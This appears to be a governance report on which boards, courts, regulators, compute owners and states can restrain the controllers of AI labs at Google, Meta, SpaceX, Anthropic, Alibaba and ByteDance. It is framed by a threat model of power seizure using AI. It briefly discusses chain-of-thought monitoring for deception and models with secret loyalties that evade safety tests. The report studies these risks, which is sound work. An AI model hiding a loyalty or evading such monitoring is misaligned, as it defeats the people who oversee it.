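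Google has also been slow to publish safety information. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the early release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

A framework may also be much less effective once a customer runs the model elsewhere. Turner notes that version 3.1 discusses detecting deception by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Google's staff cannot do this in an isolated military data centre, so nobody will unless the armed forces train their own people to do it.

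### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis came to believe that seeking a binding structure had been a mistake. He says in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, that the founders wanted a "trustless" arrangement, one that would work even if Google behaved badly. He now considers that unrealistic, because a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch" and a charter written years in advance would probably forbid the wrong things. He therefore stopped trying to get away from Google and tried to earn its trust, so that he would be present when the company made decisions about safety.

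Both objections to formal structures have some support. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within a week. The world also changed between 2018 and 2025. Hassabis defended the new AI Principles by arguing that geopolitical danger had grown and democracies' success was no longer assured, so companies needed to work with their governments. He also said the fundamental principle had always been to weigh benefits against harms. Google can also cite the drone contest, in which people inside the firm stopped a project without any outside authority.

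Kirsch disagrees in the essay *Trust is not Governance*, which describes the turn to trust as a bet and the Pentagon contract as its test. Turner agrees with Kirsch. Hassabis ran DeepMind throughout the negotiations, yet staff who wanted limits on military use got no binding provision. Turner also argues that an executive faces the same pressure in a crisis as a board member but has more reasons to give in, because the executive owns shares in the company, has friends there, and doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone outside.

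Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, since successful influence of this kind leaves few traces. The main problem with relying on it is that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a leader is winning or losing the private arguments. They also cannot preserve the influence when that leader changes jobs. Google can abandon a published rule at any time, but outsiders can at least see when it does. The removal of the weapons exclusion in 2025 gave them a year's warning that Google might accept the 2026 contract.

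### How far the case generalises

Google's management could refuse, end or rewrite every arrangement in this history, which fits the view that an owner's promise to its own subsidiary is weak. Staff won exceptions when they threatened something Google could not quickly replace, as in 2018, but those gains lasted only until management saw a stronger reason to reverse them.

However, none of these events was an attempt to seize power. Google signed a contract with an elected government that required the uses to be lawful, and many people think a technology company should not decide how an army operates. A lab's staff might accept such a contract and still refuse to help an executive take over a state. DeepMind's record is better evidence of how well promises are kept under commercial and political pressure than of how people would respond to an obvious crime.

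Labs that rent their compute have also gone back on commitments. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and it reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but in the same month it dropped a 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. Its refusal shows that a lab can keep a commitment under great pressure when its leaders want to, but DeepMind's leaders could not have refused on Google's behalf even if they had wanted to.

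An outside compute owner would probably not have stopped the Pentagon contract either. A Pentagon official listed Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX and Google among the companies that had agreed to support all lawful uses. These include Anthropic's four largest suppliers of compute. An independent DeepMind that rented from any of them could have refused the Pentagon, as Anthropic did. If it had wanted to accept, its supplier would not have objected, because it had already accepted similar terms.

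## Who can overrule the people who control Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX?

Google DeepMind's leaders answer to Alphabet's management, which is appointed by a board that Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together replace. Mark Zuckerberg can likewise replace Meta's board, and Elon Musk can replace SpaceX's. If any of these men misused his company's AI, no outside cloud company could stop him, so directors, courts, regulators, other shareholders or staff would have to.

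### How a minority stake can carry most of the votes

An ordinary share carries one vote. Many technology companies have a second class of shares that carry ten votes each and are held mostly by founders. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Public investors own 90 ordinary shares, and the founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, while owning a tenth of the company.

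More generally, if the founder's ten-vote shares make up a fraction *x* of all shares and the rest carry one vote:

founder's fraction of the votes = 10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*) = 10*x* / (1 + 9*x*)

This passes one half once *x* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Non-voting shares let a founder keep control while owning even less of the company. If the company in the example issued 100 non-voting shares to pay its staff, the founder would own 5% of the company and still have 52.6% of the votes. Alphabet has non-voting shares, and in 2026 its board asked for another 200 million of them for its staff share plan.

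| Company | Controller | Share of votes | Share of the company owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | 52.7% | Under 12% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13% |
| SpaceX | Musk | About 82% | About 42% |

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders could decide the vote. Zuckerberg and Musk can each win a shareholder vote without anyone else's agreement. The Meta figure comes from a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports Musk's 42% stake.

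SpaceX's rules also protect Musk from removal. According to its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale, only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns most of those shares. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), overseers of investment funds complained that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can be fired only if he votes against himself.

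Defenders of these structures say they free founders from investors who want quick profits. Technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, according to research by the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. But *Misalignment Under the Radar*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, links the structure to poor long-term returns. Neither finding concerns the misuse of AI. A founder with secure control could delay a dangerous model against investors' wishes, but could also ignore investors who wanted a delay.

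### What restraints remain

| Restraint | Who can trigger it | How fast it acts | Can the controller remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board or board committee | Its directors | Within days | Yes, by replacing the directors |
| Lawsuit over directors' duties | Any shareholder at Alphabet or Meta; holders of 3% of the shares at SpaceX | Usually years | Partly, through new bylaws or a move to another state |
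| Shareholder proposal | Small shareholders at Alphabet or Meta; holders of 3% at SpaceX | Once a year | The controller can simply outvote it |
| Securities disclosure | Regulators and misled investors | Weeks to years | Only by taking the company private |
| Departure of key staff | The staff | At once | No, but money may persuade some to stay |

A board can overrule a controller fastest, but even its independent directors need the controller's votes to stay on the board. Under stock-exchange rules, an independent director is roughly one with no job at the company and no close business ties to it. Seven of the ten directors Alphabet nominated in 2026 were independent, as were eleven of the twelve in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026).

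SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. Meta's directors could legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them without waiting for a shareholders' meeting, and the new board could reappoint him.

Independent committees are most useful when a controller has an obvious conflict of interest. In October 2026, committees at SpaceX and Tesla, both of which Musk runs, were considering a merger of the two companies. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla-SpaceX Merger Vote Would Need 50% of Shares* (2026), they had not agreed on terms, and Musk said the deal would need the support of half of all Tesla shares. Directors have to consider a merger on this scale, but a controller can start an ordinary-looking training run without asking them.

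### Suing the directors

Alphabet and Meta are Delaware corporations, so their directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty under that state's law. Since a 1996 case called *Caremark*, Delaware courts have held that directors can be personally liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. A shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf in a derivative suit.

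These suits are hard to win because the shareholder has to show bad faith. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. By analogy, the directors of an AI developer would be taking a legal risk if they never asked for reports on its most dangerous models. If they had a reasonable reporting system, they would probably be safe even if an executive kept a project out of it.

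Even a settlement can change how a company is run. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to end a derivative suit, begun in 2021 over its antitrust violations, by spending $500 million on compliance over ten years and creating a separate board committee for risk and compliance. It set up the committee that October and has to keep the reforms for at least four years, even if Page and Brin want to drop them.

Facebook's shareholders waited longer. They sued in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of tens of millions of users. They later accused the directors of overpaying a regulator to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The case reached trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day, for $190 million. A lawsuit that takes seven years could punish an abuse of AI, but it would be much too slow to stop one in progress.

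Controllers can also move a company's legal home to a state with more favourable law. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla, and within weeks Musk had moved SpaceX's legal home to Texas. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling almost two years after it was made. In March 2025, after reports that Meta was also thinking of leaving, Delaware made its law friendlier to controlling shareholders.

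Texas lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they can bring a derivative suit. SpaceX set its threshold at the full 3%, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. A shareholder who meets that threshold must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. The bylaws also bar jury trials and class actions. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, though SpaceX warns investors that further challenges are possible.

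### What the votes show

Shareholder proposals are usually requests that the board can ignore, so even a majority vote would not bind the controller. The results do show what other investors think, if their votes can be separated from the controller's.

Meta doesn't publish that breakdown, but it can be roughly calculated. Meta (2026) reported that about 1.76 billion one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares were present at its May 2026 meeting, for a total of 5.18 billion votes. *Meta AGM Results* attributes 3.42 billion of them to Zuckerberg, leaving about 1.76 billion for everyone else. A proposal for equal voting rights got 26.5% of the total, or about 1.37 billion votes. If Zuckerberg voted against it, as his board recommended, the other shareholders cast about 78% of their votes for it.

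| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | At least 80% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | At least 78% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | At least 59% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | At least 30% |
| Report on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | At least 19% |

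The true figures in the last column are probably higher, because some of the shares present did not vote on these proposals. Director John Elkann was re-elected with 82.7% of the vote overall, but the same method suggests he received slightly less than half of the votes that were not Zuckerberg's.

The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged Meta's shareholders to support publishing vote results by share class. Meta's board replied that its existing disclosures were enough. At Alphabet's meeting in June, a proposal for equal voting rights won 31% of all votes and an estimated 96% of the votes not held by insiders.

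So most outside shareholders want more power over the controllers, but they might not use it to supervise AI. At Meta, they were much keener on voting rights than on reports about AI, and most apparently opposed both AI proposals in the table.

SpaceX's shareholders may rarely get to vote on such questions. To submit a proposal, they must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Shareholders other than Musk together hold only about 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet the second condition without asking Musk.

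### Public filings and resignations

Securities law requires listed companies to publish accounts every quarter and to report certain major events within days. These disclosures have revealed a good deal about compute. SpaceX's filings, for example, showed what Anthropic pays it and that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2. But no rule requires a company to describe each training run or say which executives can use an unreleased model.

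Regulators can act quickly when a controller misleads investors. In August 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued him seven weeks later, and within days he agreed to pay $20 million and give up Tesla's chairmanship for three years. His statement was easy to find because it was public, but a controller who was secretly training a loyal model would not tell investors about it.

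Staff need no legal grounds to leave. Their threat to do so was strongest in the OpenAI crisis of 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees said they might follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. The threat was credible partly because Microsoft had chips for them to use. A researcher who resigns from Meta loses access to its chips, and the company can spend heavily on a replacement. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, and Musk remained in full control of the lab. Resignations can delay a project, and they may alert outsiders if the people leaving are free to explain why.

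### The 2019 Facebook order

In July 2019 the FTC tried to limit a controlling shareholder's power over one part of a company. It accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of breaking a 2012 privacy order, and imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new 20-year order, which took effect in April 2020. The new order covers privacy, but an AI regulator could impose similar controls on the use of models and compute.

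The order required Facebook's board to have an independent privacy committee. An independent nominating committee would choose its members, and only a supermajority could remove them. Facebook also had to appoint compliance officers whom the privacy committee could dismiss but Zuckerberg could not. Each quarter, Zuckerberg and these officers had to certify separately to the FTC that the privacy programme met the order's requirements, and a false certification could bring personal civil or criminal penalties. An outside assessor approved by the FTC would examine the programme every two years and report to the privacy committee every quarter.

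The rules for the assessor reflected an earlier failure. The accounting firm PwC, which assessed Facebook's privacy controls under the 2012 order, had judged them effective for a period when the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data. The new order required the assessor to gather its own evidence and not to rely mainly on what management said.

Two of the five FTC commissioners dissented from the settlement with Facebook. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did not change the company's business incentives and let its executives escape responsibility. Zuckerberg kept his majority of Facebook's shareholder votes.

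In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully. It said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that put the public at substantial risk. It also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and of letting some outside developers keep access to private data longer than it had promised. Some of this conduct predated the new order. The FTC proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme was sound. Meta called the move a political stunt and went to court to challenge the agency's authority.

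Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that about 1,500 engineers could access users' data without proper controls, in breach of the order, and that Meta had retaliated against him for raising the problem. Meta denies this.

If the FTC's account is right, the independent assessor found serious problems that the certifications had not prevented, and Zuckerberg could not dismiss the assessor for reporting them. But the FTC did not publicly accuse Meta until three years after the order took effect, and Meta could keep operating while it contested the charges. For AI, an assessor would need access to models and usage records, and a regulator would need the power to stop a project until the dispute was resolved.

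### Meta's AI rules and its Oversight Board

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, covered two kinds of catastrophe, large cyberattacks and attacks with chemical or biological weapons. If a model would uniquely enable one of the attacks Meta had described, Meta would rate the risk critical and stop development. If the model would only make such an attack considerably easier, Meta would rate the risk high and not release the model until safeguards had reduced the danger. In both cases, only a small group inside the company would have access to the model.

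Researchers inside and outside Meta would advise on the level of risk, but the framework left the final decision to "senior-level decision-makers". These were Meta executives, and Zuckerberg could overrule any of them. Meta replaced the framework with an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, when it released a model called Muse Spark. Whoever makes the final decision under the new framework still works for a company that Zuckerberg controls.

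The 2025 rules addressed possible misuse of a model by outsiders. The restriction on access could even help a company leader misuse one, because it would leave Meta's leadership with exclusive use of a dangerous capability.

Meta also has an Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that it funds through a separate trust. The Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy advice. It has considered AI-generated images that users posted, but it has no authority over Meta's directors or AI lab, including over what Meta trains or how it allocates chips. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for acting hastily when it loosened its content rules in January 2025, but Meta did not need its consent to make the changes.

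### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic rents most of its compute, but its founders also hold a narrow majority of the shareholder votes. Lichtenberg reports that this majority comes from a single special share, which keeps its voting power no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues. The founders' ordinary shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but that would not affect the special share.

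Three features make this control weaker than Zuckerberg's or Musk's. No single founder controls the special share, and if most of the founders cannot agree, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The special share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. It also cannot elect most of the board, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds that power.

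The trust acquired that power gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. Those directors could vote to dismiss the chief executive, and the founders, unlike Zuckerberg at Meta, could not vote them out. The protection may not be permanent. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, critics pointed out that a supermajority of its investors could end the trust's role, according to Fortune (2026). The trustees have never publicly overruled the founders on a major decision.

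Since Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic normally carry no votes, their strongest hold over it is as suppliers of compute.

### When one person has both the votes and the chips

Founder control and ownership of compute are separate problems, and a company can have either without the other.

| | No founder or group of founders has most of the votes | Founders have most of the votes |
|---|---|---|
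| Owns most of its compute | Microsoft, Amazon | Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX |
| Rents most of its compute | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Meta's other shareholders can't force Mark Zuckerberg out, and no outside cloud company can cut off his computing power. Microsoft doesn't depend on an outside cloud company either, but its shareholders could replace its board, which could replace Satya Nadella. Anthropic's founders could lose access to Amazon's chips even if they could outvote the company's other shareholders.

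Losing one check matters more when the other is already missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent board and an outside compute owner would each have a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous plan, and that they act independently. With both in place, the plan has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of going ahead. If the company buys its own compute, that chance rises to 70%, an increase of 21 percentage points. If the founder already controls the board, the same purchase raises the chance from 70% to 100%, an increase of 30 points.

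A controller with interests in several companies can also move chips between them. In June 2024 CNBC published internal Nvidia emails showing that Musk had told Nvidia to send 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla to X, his social network, which was closely tied to xAI. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to put them. Nvidia had complied, and Tesla's shareholders learned of the switch months later from the press.

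## Who can restrain Alibaba and ByteDance?

Alibaba and ByteDance each run an AI lab, a cloud business and a large consumer internet business under one management, much as Google does. But unlike Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, their leaders answer to the Chinese Communist Party, which directs the country's regulators, courts, police and army. Between 2020 and 2023, the state ended one technology founder's control of a company.

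### Labs, clouds and chips

Alibaba, which made its money from online shopping, trains the Qwen models. ByteDance, best known for the video apps Douyin and TikTok, has a division called Seed that trains the models behind its chatbot Doubao.

| | Alibaba | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud business | Alibaba Cloud | Volcano Engine |
| Chip design | T-Head, a subsidiary | Its own chip programme |
| Capital spending in 2026 | 118 billion yuan ($17 billion) from April to September | Reportedly up to 400–500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) for the year |
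| New outside money in 2026 | HK$80 billion from selling shares | A bank loan of about $30 billion |
| Public accounts | Every quarter | None, because it is privately held |

Alibaba spent nearly a third of its three-year, 380-billion-yuan AI and cloud budget in those two quarters, based on the figures in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). ByteDance's figures are much less certain. The highest comes from a short news item on DoNews' *字节跳动* page, and *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) cites unnamed sources. The loan is reportedly the largest in ByteDance's history (ifeng, *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降*, 2026).

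Both firms reorganised their AI work in 2026. Alibaba combined its cloud business with T-Head and put its model labs in a separate unit with the Qwen app and an office assistant, according to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The people who run the machines and those who train the models now work in different units, and Alibaba publishes separate results for each. This could make it easier for one unit to question the other, but both answer to the same chief executive, Eddie Wu. ByteDance reorganised Seed's foundation-model team in August, amid reports that it planned a model with five trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026).

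T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60% of them served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. That left fewer than 188,000 for Alibaba's own use. These totals are hard to compare with American fleets because they include chips with different amounts of computing power.

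### Who controls the two companies

Each Alibaba share carries one vote, but a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership has the right to nominate a majority of the board. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Shareholders can remove this right only with 95% of the votes cast. The partners can therefore control the board while owning few shares. Jack Ma, one of Alibaba's founders, stepped down as chairman in 2019 but remained a partner.

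Control of ByteDance is more concentrated. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, stepped down as chief executive in 2021 but reportedly holds more than half of the votes through shares with extra voting power. The company has said that he owns about 20% of it, employees another 20% and outside investors the rest.

Foreign investors would struggle to restrain whoever controls Alibaba or ByteDance. These investors own shares in Cayman Islands companies, which control parts of the Chinese businesses through contracts rather than ownership. An investor who won a lawsuit abroad might still need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

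### Compute outside China

Alibaba and ByteDance probably own a smaller share of the compute they need than Google does. Epoch AI bases its combined total for Chinese owners largely on sales of Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and on Huawei's output, and adds that Chinese companies can also obtain compute abroad.

The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips. They could still rent the same chips from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and use them over the internet. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models this way in Southeast Asia. US law already required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, but it did not cover chips that a foreign company owned and rented out (황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*).

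The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap in November 2026 with a rule that, according to its export-control bureau, should stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Under the terms described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule took effect on November 19. Data centres that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

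The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A Chinese firm therefore reaches the threshold with about 760 H100s, and the 90-day run on 60,000 chips described earlier would be 79 times the threshold. The rule also counts data centres that share work together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's work across linked sites.

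Early effects suggest that withdrawing compute can slow a developer down. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.AI, a Chinese start-up, had fallen behind schedule on its next main model. Another start-up, Moonshot AI, warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. ifeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) reports that Wu may lower Alibaba's long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Wu also expects cloud revenue to grow by 30–45% in 2027, compared with 53% in the latest quarter.

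However, export controls are a poor check on a company's leaders. The United States applies them to every company based in China, whether or not its leaders behave well, so a founder gains nothing under the rule by accepting limits on personal use of a model. The restrictions may even increase Chinese firms' control over their own machines. AsiaOne reports that Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head's chips, and that ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips while still buying from the Chinese suppliers Huawei and Cambricon. When a company moves work from a rented cluster in Malaysia to its own data centre in China, no foreign owner can see that work any longer.

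This will take time because Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has suspended some orders from Chinese chip designers, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding. T-Head's next chips will not reach large-scale production until 2027 and 2028. Until then, Alibaba and ByteDance will remain short of compute, which limits what anyone inside either company could do with it.

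### What a foreign data-centre owner can see and stop

A foreign company that owns the servers has the same usage records as any other cloud provider, but one that only leases out the building sees little more than the tenant's electricity use.

The November rule gives these companies a reason to find out more. Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026) expects cloud operators to bear the burden of checking customers. It adds that a company that breaks US export rules can lose the right to trade in the goods those rules cover, which would be ruinous for a business that needs new American chips. Malaysia is considering a law that would require data centres to disclose who operates them and what AI chips they import.

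An exception for recommender systems could require closer inspection. Online shops and social media companies may still use the chips for commercial recommendations if they meet certain conditions, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). ByteDance needs a lot of compute to choose videos for its users, and the same chips can train a language model. An operator relying on the exception would have to tell the two uses apart, perhaps from traffic between machines or from ByteDance's own statements.

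Data-centre companies have a financial reason not to scrutinise their largest customers closely. DayOne, a data-centre company in Singapore, earned 69% of its revenue from one customer in the first half of 2026. Reuters believes that customer was ByteDance, according to 황 (2026) in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. DayOne had also just arranged about $3.7 billion of extra finance to expand in Malaysia. It could hardly afford to cut off its main customer unless a government forced it to.

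Governments have shown that they can restrain Alibaba and ByteDance. Malaysia told its data centres to obey American rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Nvidia has told partners in Southeast Asia that it is temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. In practice, Washington therefore holds most of the power to block Chinese firms from using foreign compute, because it can refuse new chips to the companies that own the data centres.

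### Registration and security assessment

Inside China, the state most routinely restrains these companies by controlling which AI services reach the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion and to register the service's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

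A technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to test their models for 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Each company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for the test. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in another set, which contains at least 500 questions that it ought to refuse.

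These tests would probably miss a secret loyalty. A model could give acceptable answers to all 1,000 questions and still favour its maker's founder when given a particular instruction. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal deployment, where a lab's leaders would have their best chance of exclusive access.

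### State shareholdings and party committees

The state also holds small stakes in some internet companies, often called golden shares because they carry more influence than their size suggests. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in Beijing. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats, which went to an official with a background in internet regulation. In January 2023 a similar investor bought 1% of an Alibaba digital media subsidiary.

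One director out of three cannot win a vote alone, but has influence through connections to officials who can withdraw the company's licences and through early knowledge of the company's plans. Both investments are in businesses that publish news or entertainment. ByteDance has said that its state shareholder has no role in the parent company or in TikTok. Neither stake is known to give the state a formal vote over Seed's or Qwen's training runs.

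Alibaba and ByteDance both have Communist Party committees made up of their own employees. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for the organisation's activities.

A committee member in the lab might hear about a suspicious project and could report it to officials outside the company whose jobs do not depend on its founder. That is an advantage over an ordinary internal monitor. But committee members depend on the company for their pay and promotion, and senior managers may lead the committee. Zhang Fuping, for instance, was both ByteDance's party secretary and a vice-president. Such a person could have reasons to watch the firm and also to protect it from the party.

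### Direct intervention

Officials can also give orders. In April 2018 the media regulator considered ByteDance's popular joke-sharing app vulgar and made the company close it. Zhang publicly apologised the next day and promised to strengthen the party's work inside the company and expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

The state has also intervened in compute. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. According to Feng's report on ByteDance's 2026 budget, the company gave domestic chips a larger share partly because Beijing wanted it to. State-owned companies run China's electricity grid, so the government could cut power to the data centres of a company that disobeyed.

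The Chinese state can thus restrain Alibaba and ByteDance in the same ways a cloud company could restrain a lab that rents its computing power. It can refuse new chips, shut down installed ones and demand to see records. It also has powers that no cloud company has, such as arresting the companies' leaders.

### The halt to Ant's listing

The clearest case of the state overruling someone who controls a company is Ant Group, the financial company behind the payment app Alipay. Ma controlled just over half of Ant's votes, and Alibaba owned about a third of it. In the autumn of 2020, Ant was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, the largest listing ever attempted.

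In a speech in Shanghai on October 24, Ma accused Chinese regulators of holding back innovation and compared the country's banks to pawnshops. Four financial regulators summoned him and two Ant executives on November 2. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant halted the Hong Kong sale too. The exchange said changes in financial regulation might mean Ant no longer met the conditions for listing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that President Xi Jinping had personally made the decision.

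In December 2020 the competition authority began to investigate Alibaba, and in April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. Regulators also ordered Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ant announced new voting arrangements that cut Ma's share of the votes from about 53% to 6%. That July, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan.

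The state stopped Ma's plan within ten days of the speech and ended his control of Ant within about two years and three months. Ma had little chance to resist, since no court was likely to order the regulators to back down. The derivative suit against Facebook's directors, by contrast, took seven years, and Zuckerberg kept his majority.

Regulators had real concerns about Ant, which arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans but left banks to supply most of the money and bear most of the losses. Yet the securities regulator had cleared the Shanghai sale less than two weeks before the exchange suspended it. Outsiders still cannot tell how much of the outcome was due to financial risk and how much to the speech.

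Ant's planned listing was also easy to stop because it was public, had a fixed date and needed official approval. A secret training run has none of these features. The case shows that the party can remove a controller once it wants to, but it is little evidence of whether the party would notice a controller who hid the misuse of a model.

### How closely does the party direct these firms?

Specialists disagree about how much control the party has in ordinary times. In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), the political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that the party increasingly puts its political survival above economic growth. They point to party cells, state investment in private firms and demands for political loyalty, which blur the line between state and private business. On this view, Alibaba's managers would try to anticipate what the party wanted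 even without an order.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a less steady system in *High Wire* (2024). Top leaders cannot watch every industry closely and depend for information on lower officials, whom technology firms lobby. Regulation therefore stays loose for years, then suddenly becomes harsh when the leadership sees a threat. Ant fits this pattern, since officials had let it grow for most of a decade.

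Companies and academics can also influence the rules. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures required training data to be accurate. After public comments, the final version required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research organisation, has traced how Chinese scholars, firms and officials bargain over such rules before the leadership approves them.

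If Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai are right, a founder would struggle to hide a project from the party for long, but if Zhang is right, officials might overlook it for years, especially while they wanted the company to catch up with American labs. The public evidence fits Zhang's account better on technical matters, because the known state directors and content tests deal with what companies publish, not how they allocate chips.

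### Whom the state's check protects

The party has strong reasons to stop a founder from seizing power with AI. It would not tolerate a large force of AI workers loyal to him, and it would want to know if a model sold to a ministry secretly served Zhang Yiming. A founder would also have to defeat a state that already controls the police and the army. A private coup therefore looks less likely in China than the founders' control over their companies might suggest.

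The party has no such reason to restrain itself. Forethought's warnings about loyal AI workforces and exclusive access apply to heads of state as well as company executives. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so officials could ask a lab for early or private use of a model and expect the lab to keep the request secret. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military against American targets. Alibaba called the allegation false.

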